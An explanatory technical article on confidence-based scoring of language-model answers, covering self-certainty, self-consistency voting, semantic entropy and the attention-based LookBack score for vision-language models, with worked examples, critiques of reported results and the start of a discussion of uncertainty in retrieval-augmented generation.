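# Scoring language-model answers by whether their confident steps draw on a given source: documents, tool outputs and instructions

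## How can a model's own confidence be used to choose among its answers?

A large language model can give several different answers to the same question, some better than others. Response scoring assigns a number to each answer, so that a system can keep the best one, or none if all the numbers are low. Training a second model as a judge is one way to get these numbers, but it requires labelled data and computing time, and the judge can be wrong about material unlike its training data. Other methods need fewer resources because they use what the model computes anyway while it writes: how probable its own words were, and how often repeated attempts end at the same answer. Many answers should rest on a particular piece of the input, such as a photograph, a retrieved document, the output of a calculator or a user's instruction, but these methods may still give a high score to a fluent answer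 that ignores that piece.

### Probabilities, samples and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step $t$, it uses the prompt $x$ and the tokens produced so far, $y_{<t}$, to compute a probability $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for every possible next token $y_t$ in its vocabulary. The system then draws a token at random from that distribution, appends it, and repeats until the answer ends, so one prompt can lead to many answers. Greedy decoding avoids the randomness by taking the most probable token at every step.

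Best-of-N selection draws N answers to one prompt, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest score. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports an experiment that drew 32 answers per question from Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. At least one answer was right for 87.9% of the questions, while the most common answer was right for 77.1%. A better way of selecting among the same answers could therefore raise accuracy by up to about 11 percentage points.

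Attention is the mechanism by which each step draws on earlier text. The model has a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads. At step $t$, head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives every earlier position $k$ a weight $a_{t,k}^{(\ell,h)}$ of zero or more, and the weights of one head sum to one:

$$\sum_k a_{t,k}^{(\ell,h)} = 1$$

Each attention head uses its weights to mix the information stored at the positions it attends to. The weights sum to 1, so a head that puts 0.3 on a document has 0.7 left for everything else. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads computes 1,024 sets of weights for every token it generates, and these can differ a great deal. Output-space confidence, which is any score computed only from the probabilities the model gives to its output tokens, does not use these weights.

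### Two confidence scores

The simplest such score is the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer of length $T$:

$$\text{AvgLogP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This score is always zero or below, and closer to zero means more confident. The probability of a whole answer is a product of many numbers below one, so without the division by $T$, long answers would almost always score lower than short ones. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, remark that this correction has had some practical success but little theoretical justification.

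Average log-probability uses only the tokens that the system actually drew. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) distinguishes scores of this kind from distributional ones, which use the probabilities of the entire vocabulary at each step. Self-certainty is a distributional score. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, define it, for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, as

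$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\bigl(V\cdot p(j \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

A model's confidence in an answer can be scored as the distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between a uniform distribution and the model's own distribution over tokens, averaged across the answer's steps. If all tokens are equally probable, the score is zero. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a step with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 scores 0.43, and a step with 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 scores 2.08. Every token in the vocabulary has equal weight in the sum, so the score depends mostly on how close to zero the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are.

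Kang and colleagues preferred self-certainty for practical reasons. In their experiments, selecting by perplexity (average log-probability in another form) often picked responses that contained no answer, many of them stuck in repetition. The other measures they tried also tended to rise with response length, while self-certainty mostly did not.

### Counting votes

Self-consistency ignores the probabilities and counts. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled many worked solutions to each problem, discarded the working, and took a majority vote over the final answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$:

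$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Voting selects the most common answer among several samples. It assumes that many valid lines of reasoning lead to the same right answer, whereas mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. With 40 samples per question from Google's PaLM-540B, voting raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%.

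A vote needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, but two good summaries of a report are hardly ever identical. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) instead put all the samples into a new prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one. With PaLM 2-L and eight samples, this method scored 90.2% on GSM8K, against 90.4% for the ordinary vote. On TruthfulQA, whose free-form answers can't simply be counted, an automatic judge rated 67.7% of the selected answers truthful, up from 62.1% for greedy decoding. More samples did not always help; GSM8K accuracy fell when the number rose from eight to sixteen, perhaps because the prompt had become long and language models count imperfectly.

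Voting and confidence can select different answers. In an invented example, someone asks when a town library opened, and the true year is 1931. The model produces five differently worded answers, each three tokens long to keep the arithmetic short.

| Sample | Year given | Token probabilities | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1931 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | −0.36 |
| 2 | 1931 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | −0.34 |
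| 3 | 1931 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.7 | −0.41 |
| 4 | 1913 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | −0.14 |
| 5 | 1930 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.6 | −0.59 |

The majority vote gives 1931. Best-of-N selection by average log-probability gives 1913, because sample 4 has the highest average by a clear margin. The vote happens to be right here, but the five rows could look the same if the library had opened in 1913.

One compromise is to weight each sample's vote by its confidence. If the weight is the geometric mean of the sample's token probabilities, 1931 gets 2.07 votes and 1913 gets 0.87. Wang and colleagues tried this weighting on GSM8K and got 74.1%, no better than plain counting, because the model had given nearly the same normalised probability to all of its solutions. Kang and colleagues instead rank the $N$ samples by self-certainty and give the sample at rank $r$ a vote of $(N-r+1)^p$, a variant of the Borda count. A larger $p$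 gives confidence more influence. If we rank the samples in the table by average log-probability instead, 1931 wins by 29 to 25 with $p=2$, and 1913 wins by 125 to 99 with $p=3$.

### Uncertainty about the question as a whole

Entropy measures how widely the possible answers to a question spread. The predictive entropy of a prompt $x$ is

$$PE(x) = -\sum_y P(y \mid x)\log P(y \mid x)$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers $y$. Low entropy means that a few answers take most of the probability. The trouble is that different wordings count as different answers. In an example from Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, a model asked for the capital of France gives probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The entropy is 0.94, exactly what it would be if the middle answer were "Rome".

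Semantic entropy repairs this by adding up the probabilities of answers that share a meaning before taking the entropy:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\log P(c \mid x), \qquad P(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} P(y \mid x)$$

Each $c$ is a group of answers with one meaning. In the Paris case the two groups have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33. Nobody can list every possible answer, so the method samples some (ten per question in the main experiments of Farquhar and colleagues) and uses a language model to check whether each of two answers implies the other. If the token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can replace them. The library example then has groups of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 and an entropy of 0.95, on a scale from 0 for full agreement to 1.61 for five different meanings. Because the entropy is one number for the whole question, a system can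 use it to withhold an answer but cannot use it alone to pick one of the five.

### How well the scores work

Researchers often judge a confidence score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Over 30 combinations of task and model, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for ordinary entropy. They left out the reference passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when the passages were in the prompt. Their result therefore concerns answers from memory. Kuhn and colleagues did include a supporting paragraph in the prompt for one dataset, CoQA, where semantic entropy reached an AUROC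 of 0.77. They checked only whether the answers matched the reference answers, so their test doesn't show whether the model used the paragraph.

A high AUROC can also mislead anyone who wants to choose among answers. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* with two questions, each answered ten times. Nine answers to the first question are right, and all ten score 1. Only one answer to the second is right, and all ten score 0. The AUROC is 0.9 for the twenty answers pooled, but 0.5 within either question, so the score is useless for picking an answer. They found a similar but less extreme pattern in five reasoning models. Four confidence measures, including self-certainty, were all better at identifying questions the model was likely to get right than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question, which is the ability best-of-N selection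 depends on. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, that separation was close to chance.

The original results for self-certainty fit that picture fairly well. Kang and colleagues, who presented their paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, ran most of their tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. On three sets of maths problems and one set of exercises in predicting a program's output, greedy decoding averaged 46.02%, selection by self-certainty alone 52.71%, and self-consistency 56.15%. The rank-weighted vote did best, at 56.51% with the most favourable of the four exponents they report, but that is only 0.36 points above self-consistency, and the exponent needs tuning.

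Self-certainty is more clearly useful when majority voting can't work. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, almost every sample is a different program, so there is no majority to choose. Self-certainty beat greedy decoding there on both models tested, and it also beat universal self-consistency on the larger one, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B. But code is an unusual kind of open-ended writing, so these results are little evidence that self-certainty would work for summaries or advice.

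Work from autumn 2026 is less favourable to adding confidence to voting. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared confidence-weighted votes with plain majority votes across 280 combinations of method, dataset and model. After statistical correction, confidence weighting did not beat plain voting in any of them. The paper also found that when a model works in its reasoning mode, writing out long working before it answers, two independently drawn wrong answers are more likely to coincide, so agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. Zhou and colleagues do report a gain from confidence, 79.54% against 78.71% for a vote over 256 samples. The larger benefit was an 82.4% cut in generated tokens, achieved by using early confidence to decide how many samples each question needed.

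### Answers that should rest on a source

In most of these tests, the model receives only the question, but many practical systems give it more to work with. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches for documents and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that retrieval, unlike fine-tuning, leaves the model's weights unchanged. In tool use, the model writes a request to another program, such as a calculator or a database, and the system adds the result to the context before the model continues. Instruction following is a similar case, although an instruction such as "reply in German, in under fifty words" sets a requirement rather than supplying facts as a document does. In each setting, the answer should be based on a specific part of the input, which is its designated source.

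Agreement with that source is faithfulness, which differs from correctness, or agreement with the facts. Suppose the search step finds a leaflet that misprints the town library's opening year as 1913 instead of 1931. The answer "1913" is faithful but incorrect, while "1931", recalled from training data, is correct but unfaithful. Someone who wants a summary of the leaflet needs the first answer, and someone planning the library's centenary needs the second. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the word "hallucination" has come to cover failures of both kinds. Their own method, semantic entropy, targets wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Semantic entropy is zero whether the model copies the misprint every time or disregards the leaflet and recalls 1931 every time, because all the samples agree in both cases.

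*LookBack* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) proposed a score for answers about images that combines token probability with attention to the image. Such a score is source-aware, meaning that it depends on how the model used the designated source as well as on how confident the model was. The paper suggested that the same principle may apply to retrieved documents, tool outputs and instructions, but its experiments covered only images. It is still an open question whether a score can distinguish between two equally confident answers when one drew on one of these other sources and the other would have been the same without it.

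## How does the LookBack score check an answer against an image?

Cho and colleagues, working at Yonsei University in Seoul, designed LookBack for large vision-language models, which are language models that accept pictures as well as text. Such a model converts a picture into vision tokens, which take up positions in the prompt beside the words of the question. LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the three models in the paper, always uses 576 of them. The other two, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, can use more than 2,000 for a detailed picture. The model then writes its answer token by token in the usual way, so average log-probability and self-certainty apply without any change. (Lookback Lens, despite the name, is a different method, made for text.)

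### Confidence with and without the picture

The paper starts with a source-removal test, which compares a model's scores with and without the source. Each model wrote 25 candidate answers to a question about an image, and Cho and colleagues ranked them by self-certainty. They then removed the image from the prompt and ranked the same 25 answers again. The same answer ranked first both times in 36% to 64% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. Two unrelated rankings would agree on the top answer only 4% of the time, which means much of what self-certainty measures does not depend on the image.

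Cho and colleagues say that removing the image "barely changes" the selection, which seems too strong. By the same figures, the top answer changed in 36% to 64% of cases. Some of those changes may be trivial, since 25 short answers to one question will include near-duplicates, but if the score didn't depend on the image at all, the top answer would never change.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) also supports the basic worry. It takes the 20% of a model's answers that are least sensitive to the image and counts how many are wrong even though the model's confidence is above its median for that benchmark. On HallusionBench, where the picture can conflict with what a model would expect from language alone, 25% to 30% of these low-sensitivity answers were confident errors for most models. On POPE, a simpler test of whether an object is present, the range was 5% to 15%. Part of that difference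 must come from models being wrong more often on HallusionBench.

A model's confidence can even rise when it has no usable image. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the declared confidence of MedGemma, a medical model from Google, in its chosen answer was 57 out of 100 with a real mammogram and 95 with a blank or absent image. InternVL's declared confidence rose from 18.5 to 57.6 when junk replaced the mammogram. Declared confidence is a different measure from self-certainty, so these figures support Cho and colleagues only indirectly.

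*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It tests methods for detecting invented content by replacing the image with a blank one while keeping the original captions and their labels. A method that depends on the image should perform worse after the swap. Methods that use token likelihood or entropy were among the most sensitive to it. SVAR, which uses attention to the image, kept its high performance on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a blank image, although it got worse on two newer models. So output-space confidence can respond to the image, and including attention in a score doesn't guarantee that the score will.

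### Which words look at the picture

Cho and colleagues also examined which parts of an answer have high confidence. They labelled every word by its part of speech, standardised each score within each model and benchmark pair, and averaged the scores by word class. Attention to the image was generally higher for nouns, proper nouns, adjectives and numerals than for function words. Function words often had higher self-certainty, because grammar makes them predictable. Results were noisier for some rare word classes.

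An ordinary average over a whole answer gives every token the same weight. In "there is a dog on the sofa", a model can be sure of "is", "a" and "the" whatever the picture contains, yet those tokens count as much as "dog" and "sofa". The analysis supports giving more weight to the words that refer to the image, but it doesn't show that attention is higher when "dog" is right than when it is wrong.

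### How the formula works

LookBack first measures source attention, the share of attention that a generation step gives to the tokens of the designated source. The paper calls it the visual lookback score. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of positions that hold vision tokens, and the model has $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, then

$$A_t = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{S}} a_{t,k}^{(\ell,h)}$$

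$A_t$ is the total weight that each head puts on the image, averaged over the heads. If there were only two heads, one putting 0.5 of its weight on the image and the other 0.1, $A_t$ would be 0.3.

Next, each token gets a score that combines its probability $p_t$ with its source attention:

$$u_t = \log p_t + \alpha\log A_t = \log\bigl(p_t\cdot A_t^{\alpha}\bigr)$$

Both $p_t$ and $A_t$ lie between zero and one, so their logarithms are never positive, and a token scores well only if neither value is very low. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much attention affects the score. When $\alpha=0$, the score depends only on the probability.

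The last step averages the token scores, giving more weight to tokens with more source attention:

$$q_t = \frac{A_t^{\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T}A_j^{\lambda}}, \qquad S = \sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t\,u_t$$

At $\lambda=0$ every token counts equally, and as $\lambda$ grows the average concentrates on the token with the most attention. Cho and colleagues derive the weights $q$ by maximising $\lambda$ times the weighted average of $\log A_t$, plus the entropy of the weights, with the weights constrained to sum to one. The first term favours tokens that attend to the image, and the entropy term keeps the weight from all going to one token. Because the weights sum to one, an answer can't raise its score just by adding more descriptive words.

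As an example with invented numbers, suppose a photograph shows a green apple and a model generates two answers, each two tokens long. The settings are $\alpha=0.25$ and $\lambda=1.25$.

| Answer | Token probabilities | Source attention | Average log-probability | LookBack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red apple" | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.05, 0.05 | −0.105 | −0.854 |
| "green apple" | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.20, 0.20 | −0.223 | −0.626 |

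The LookBack score picks "green apple", although confidence alone would pick "red apple". Each token of "red apple" scores $\log 0.9 + 0.25\log 0.05 = -0.854$, while each token of "green apple" scores $\log 0.8 + 0.25\log 0.20 = -0.626$. The weights make no difference here because both tokens of each answer have the same attention.

### A token with little attention can drop out

The weights cause trouble when attention varies within an answer. In another example invented for this report, an answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. The first is well tied to the image, with source attention of 0.30. The second is a doubtful detail, and the table shows what happens as its attention falls.

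| Source attention of second token | Its token score | Its weight | LookBack score of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.913 | 37.6% | −0.597 |
| 0.10 | −1.086 | 20.2% | −0.544 |
| 0.01 | −1.662 | 1.4% | −0.424 |

The token's own score gets worse, as it should, but its weight shrinks faster, so the answer as a whole scores better. At 0.01 the doubtful token barely counts in the average. The first token alone would have scored −0.406, so adding an unsupported detail has hardly hurt the answer's score. This is a drawback in a score meant to catch details that the model made up without using the image.

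A little calculus shows when this happens. The derivative of the answer's score with respect to the log of one token's attention is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \log A_t} = q_t\bigl[\alpha + \lambda(u_t - S)\bigr]$$

This is negative whenever $u_t$ is more than $\alpha/\lambda$ below $S$, in which case less attention improves the answer's score. In the example, $\alpha/\lambda$ is 0.2, so this happens even for a mildly weak token. Cho and colleagues used $\alpha=7.0$ and $\lambda=1.5$ for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which raises the threshold to about 4.7. With those settings, the same answer's score worsens from −9.68 to −9.84 as the second token's attention falls from 0.20 to 0.10, but improves to −8.68 when attention falls to 0.01.

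In practice, $A_t$ may never fall that low, because it averages over hundreds of heads and some of them probably attend to the image whatever the model is writing. If attention only ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 within an answer, the problem would be smaller but would remain, since the token with the least attention would have 42% of the weight of the token with the most at $\lambda=1.25$.

This is consistent with an experiment in the paper that tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on one benchmark. Raising $\lambda$ steadily improved performance when $\alpha$ was zero, but when $\alpha$ was 7, performance peaked at a moderate $\lambda$ and then fell, which Cho and colleagues attribute to the weighting becoming too sharp. Raising $\alpha$ helped only modestly with equal weights and more with $\lambda=1.5$, so the two parts of the formula seem to work better together.

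### Results on three models

The main experiments used four benchmarks:

- VQAv2 asks short questions about photographs and compares the answers with those of several people.
- CHAIR checks which objects a caption mentions against a list of what is in the picture.
- AMBER does something similar for a wider range of visual errors.
- HallusionBench, described above, relies on a GPT-based judge to decide whether each answer is correct.

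The measure for CHAIR and AMBER was F1, which increases when a description includes more of the things in the image and fewer things that aren't there.

The other methods in the comparison were self-certainty, universal self-consistency, CLIPScore and VAUQ. CLIPScore uses a separate model to measure how similar a text is to an image. *VAUQ*, by Park, Oh and colleagues, tests how far the model's uncertainty depends on visual evidence. The table gives the results for 25 candidates. "Best possible" means always choosing the best of the 25.

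| Model | Benchmark | Random pick | Self-certainty | Best rival | LookBack | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VQAv2 | 60.40 | 65.70 | 66.53 | 67.60 | 92.50 |
| | CHAIR | 71.52 | 73.53 | 73.53 | 74.43 | 90.55 |
| | HallusionBench | 43.82 | 46.19 | 46.19 | 48.22 | 94.42 |
| | AMBER | 64.08 | 63.45 | 65.25 | 65.74 | 83.83 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VQAv2 | 62.23 | 65.47 | 66.83 | 67.47 | 91.17 |
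| | CHAIR | 73.22 | 71.97 | 74.80 | 75.28 | 91.47 |
| | HallusionBench | 57.36 | 58.04 | 58.21 | 61.93 | 92.89 |
| | AMBER | 73.84 | 74.30 | 74.64 | 75.92 | 89.91 |
| InternVL3-8B | VQAv2 | 61.33 | 66.67 | 69.77 | 72.57 | 94.80 |
| | CHAIR | 77.78 | 78.24 | 78.28 | 78.22 | 91.72 |
| | HallusionBench | 57.19 | 56.85 | 59.39 | 56.85 | 91.71 |
| | AMBER | 79.45 | 81.67 | 81.67 | 82.07 | 92.76 |

Cho and colleagues also ran everything with five candidates, which makes 24 combinations of model, benchmark and candidate number. LookBack came first outright in 19, tied in one and lost in four. Its average over benchmarks and candidate numbers beat the best rival's by 1.31 points on LLaVA-1.5-7B, 1.74 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.69 on InternVL3-8B.

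Three of LookBack's four losses were on InternVL3-8B. With that model, LookBack did slightly worse than a random pick on HallusionBench with 25 candidates. On CHAIR it finished behind every rival, though only by a few hundredths of a point. Tuning would not have reversed the HallusionBench loss, because the best of the 168 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ that Cho and colleagues tried reached 58.71, still below CLIPScore's 59.39.

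Cho and colleagues suggest a reason, using a failure case in which the question was whether some stuffed animals were bigger than a baby. LookBack chose a wrong answer whose tokens attended strongly to the toys, the baby and the comparison between them. Attention can show that the model consulted the right things, but not that it compared them correctly, and Cho and colleagues point out that HallusionBench has many questions of this type. That may explain the InternVL3-8B result, but it is hard to reconcile with the result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where LookBack's lead over the best rival was largest on HallusionBench.

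LookBack's choices fall far short of the best possible ones everywhere. Averaged over the four benchmarks with 25 candidates, LookBack closed between 13% and 15% of the distance from a random pick to the best one. The best candidate is a somewhat unfair standard, since on a question with only a few plausible answers, 25 attempts will often include the right one by luck. A random pick may also be too weak a baseline, because the candidates were sampled at temperature 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more likely than usual. Some of the gain over a random pick may only undo damage from the sampling, and the main comparison doesn't include greedy decoding.

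### How stable are the gains?

The settings differ by model, so tuning might explain LookBack's better results. Cho and colleagues say the settings differ because the two logarithms in the token score have different scales in different models. LLaVA-1.5-7B has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, against about 151,000 for the other two models, and a larger vocabulary tends to lower $\log p_t$. More vision tokens tend to raise $A_t$, and the constant $\alpha$ has to compensate for both effects.

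With $\alpha=0.25$ and $\lambda=1.25$ for all three models, the overall average dropped only from 68.62 to 68.43, still above the best competing method's 67.28. The whole drop came from LLaVA-1.5-7B. This is reassuring, but InternVL3-8B already used these values, so the comparison didn't test how sensitive that model is to changing them.

When the five-candidate experiment was repeated with two more random seeds on two models and two benchmarks, LookBack had the highest mean score in all four cases. Its leads ranged from 0.19 to 0.56 points. In three of the four cases, the lead was smaller than the standard deviation of LookBack's own score across seeds. The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons.

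Cho and colleagues also compared LookBack with self-certainty using human judges. The two methods chose different LLaVA-1.5-7B captions for 779 of 1,000 CHAIR images. They drew 50 of those cases and asked six people about each one. The judges preferred LookBack's caption in 50.3% of the 300 judgments and self-certainty's in 35.0%, and called the rest ties. By image, LookBack won 27, lost 14 and tied 9. A sign test on the 41 images without a tie gives a p-value of about 0.06, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. The automatic measure showed no difference on the same 50 images, with 13 wins for each method and 24 ties.

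### Replacing the picture with a random one

The most informative experiment in the paper is a source-swap test. Cho and colleagues replaced the image with a wrong one rather than removing it, because removal changes the prompt's format, which alone could disturb a model's probabilities. For each question, LLaVA-1.5-7B generated 25 candidate answers with the correct image in the prompt. The model then scored the same candidates again with an image drawn at random from the same benchmark.

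If a score depends on the picture, its advantage over a random pick should disappear.

| Benchmark | Score | Right picture | Random picture | Share of gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | Self-certainty | 65.70 | 63.10 | 49.1% |
| | LookBack | 67.60 | 59.50 | 112.5% |
| CHAIR | Self-certainty | 73.53 | 73.64 | −5.5% |
| | LookBack | 74.43 | 71.81 | 90.0% |

LookBack lost 90.0% to 112.5% of its gain. A loss above 100%, as on VQAv2, means it did worse than a random pick. Self-certainty kept about half of its gain on VQAv2 and all of it on CHAIR. On average, self-certainty's top candidate was the same with either picture 59.4% of the time, compared with 27.8% for LookBack.

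The comparison is convincing because the candidate answers are the same in both conditions, so any change in the result must come from the scoring. The result is especially clear on CHAIR, where self-certainty picked captions equally well whether or not the model was given the image they described, so its advantage over chance came from the text. But on VQAv2, half of self-certainty's gain did depend on the image, which is another reason not to assume that confidence ignores it.

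The test shows that LookBack's score depends on the image, but not that the model needed the image to write the answer. Cho and colleagues say that the control gives no evidence about the generator. They also ran it only on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where $\alpha$ is 7.0. The other models used 0.5 and 0.25, so attention affected their token scores much less. LookBack's source sensitivity, meaning how much the score changes when the source does, could well be lower for them.

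### What it costs

LookBack needs no second model and no extra pass, because the model computes the attention weights anyway. The formula uses only the total weight on the image at each step, so a program can add it up during generation and keep just 100 numbers for a 100-token answer. Storing every weight would take about 72 million numbers for a context of 700 tokens and 32 layers of 32 heads. In the paper's timings, LookBack added modest overhead and took much less time than VAUQ or universal self-consistency.

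Those timings exclude generating the candidates, which can also be slower. Fast attention routines such as FlashAttention-2 save time and memory by never writing out the full table of attention weights, so a system that needs to read the weights has to use a slower routine. *VisConf* (Usman, Ayub and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on a small Qwen model. It was negligible with 8 or 16 candidates, but with 32 the run took 18% longer.

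### A retest on longer answers

Usman and colleagues also tested LookBack independently. They had three models reason step by step through questions about images from MathVista (mathematical), MMMU-Pro (college-level) and MMStar (general). The models could write up to 2,048 tokens per answer, far more than a short answer or a caption needs. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three benchmarks and over pools of 8, 16 and 32 answers.

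| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma4-E2B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 48.51 | 56.55 | 47.34 | 50.80 |
| Self-certainty | 49.89 | 58.98 | 49.62 | 52.83 |
| LookBack, $\alpha=0.5$ | 50.33 | 58.05 | 49.72 | 52.70 |
| LookBack, $\alpha=0.25$ | 50.17 | 54.77 | 49.42 | 51.45 |
| Majority vote | 54.51 | 61.49 | 50.14 | 55.38 |

LookBack was no better than self-certainty at picking one answer here, and both were well behind a plain majority vote. Usman and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they treated LookBack fairly by using $\alpha=0.5$ in their main comparison, because LookBack did better with it than with the recommended shared setting.

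The score again did poorly with InternVL3-8B. With $\alpha=0.25$, the value that Cho and colleagues had chosen for this model, accuracy fell from 56.31% with 8 candidates to 52.99% with 32. A useful score should benefit from more candidates, but accuracy fell below that of a random pick, which means that the top-scoring answers were worse than average. Vanishing weights could be part of the explanation. A long solution has many tokens that can drop out of the average, and having more candidates makes it more likely that some wrong answer benefits. Doubling $\alpha$ while keeping $\lambda$ fixed makes the effect less common, and it did improve the results. But Usman and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and there may be others.

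Another difficulty is that LookBack's weights would favour the opening of a long answer. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) finds, on all four of its benchmarks, that attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of tokens and then steadily declines, while attention to the model's own earlier text grows. If $A_t$ fell from 0.30 near the start to 0.05 near the end, a late token would have about a tenth of the weight of an early one. A worked solution often describes the picture first, and the reasoning that decides the answer comes later, where the weights would be lower.

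Cho and colleagues argue for matching confidence with attention token by token, so that the score reflects whether the confident steps are the ones that draw on the image. In their retest, Usman and colleagues checked this on Qwen2.5-VL-3B by multiplying self-certainty and image attention at each token, then shuffling the attention values among the tokens of the same answer. Shuffling should lower the AUROC if the matching matters, but within individual questions the AUROC was 0.537 with the tokens properly matched and 0.540 after shuffling. Multiplying the whole-answer averages of the two measures also gave 0.540, compared with 0.528 for self-certainty alone and 0.531 for attention alone.

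Attention added a little information, but knowing which tokens it belonged to added none. This counts against the idea that confident steps should be the ones that draw on the source. The result is not decisive, because the test used one small model and a simpler product than LookBack's formula, and all of these AUROC values are close to chance.

LookBack did better when used to weight votes. When Usman and colleagues weighted each answer's vote by its LookBack rank, average accuracy was 55.86%, compared with 55.38% for an unweighted vote. Their own score, which multiplies an answer's average attention by a rescaled version of its average self-certainty, reached 56.36% when used to weight votes in the same way.

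### The proposal to go beyond images

Cho and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. LookBack needs access to attention weights, so it can't be used with models that return only text. Attention is a proxy for using the image, and its reliability may vary with the model's architecture. It also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. They tested fairly short answers about single images and left long reasoning, multiple images and video for later work.

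The paper also describes two possible extensions. The score could be used while the model is still writing, which would require estimating the weights before the answer is complete. The same principle could also be applied to retrieved documents, tool outputs and instruction tokens. A scorer for these cases should assess both how likely the answer is and "whether high-confidence generation steps refer back to the intended source".

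The formula is not specific to images, so $\mathcal{S}$ could also hold the token positions of a leaflet, a calculator's result or the words "reply in German". The constants would need to be reset for shorter sources. A calculator's result may be three tokens long, while an image takes up hundreds, so $A_t$ would be correspondingly smaller for the calculator's result.

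## Does ordinary confidence register whether a document supports the answer?

Cho and colleagues designed LookBack because confidence often ranked the same answer first even after they removed the image. Such a score makes most sense for documents if ordinary confidence has a similar weakness there. Confidence does go wrong when a model answers from retrieved documents, but researchers have most closely studied a different failure.

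### Five conditions

In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) state five conditions, which they call axioms, for how an uncertainty score should change when a system adds a document to the prompt, as in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Higher uncertainty means lower confidence. They compare the model's answer to the question alone with its answer when it also has the document. Four of their examples use the name of Manchester United's stadium, Old Trafford.

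| Situation | Example | Uncertainty with the document should be |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, document supports it | "Old Trafford" both times, and the document names Old Trafford | lower |
| Same answer, document contradicts it | "Wembley Stadium" both times, although the document names Old Trafford | higher |
| Wrong answer becomes right | "Wembley Stadium" becomes "Old Trafford", as in the document | lower |
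| Right answer becomes wrong | "Old Trafford" becomes "Wembley Stadium", against the document | higher |
| Same answer, unrelated document | The author of *The Origin of Species*, with a document about something else | about the same |

These conditions assume that the document is true and doesn't contradict itself. Under that assumption, faithfulness and correctness coincide, so the framework doesn't cover the leaflet that misprints the library's opening year. Soudani and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions also omit the case where a model switches from one wrong answer to another.

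The conditions for changed answers follow from the stronger rule that a false answer always has more uncertainty than a true one. A score that obeyed this rule would have an AUROC of 1, which no real score achieves. The experiments use a looser test, based on the average change in the score and the share of questions where it moves in the right direction.

### The experiment

Soudani and colleagues tested Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B, both small and now old, on about 3,000 questions each from NQ-open (real Google queries), TriviaQA, and PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and things. For each question, they computed the uncertainty scores from ten answers sampled at temperature 1 and judged correctness by the model's most likely answer.

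The documents came from BM25, which matches words; Contriever, which uses a neural network to match meanings; and BM25 with a second model reordering its results. At the extremes, one setting always gave the model a document known to contain the answer, and another gave it a random document from the collection.

The comparison covered seven uncertainty scores, including predictive entropy and semantic entropy. Some of the others weight tokens by their importance to the meaning, and the rest use only how similar the ten answers are to each other.

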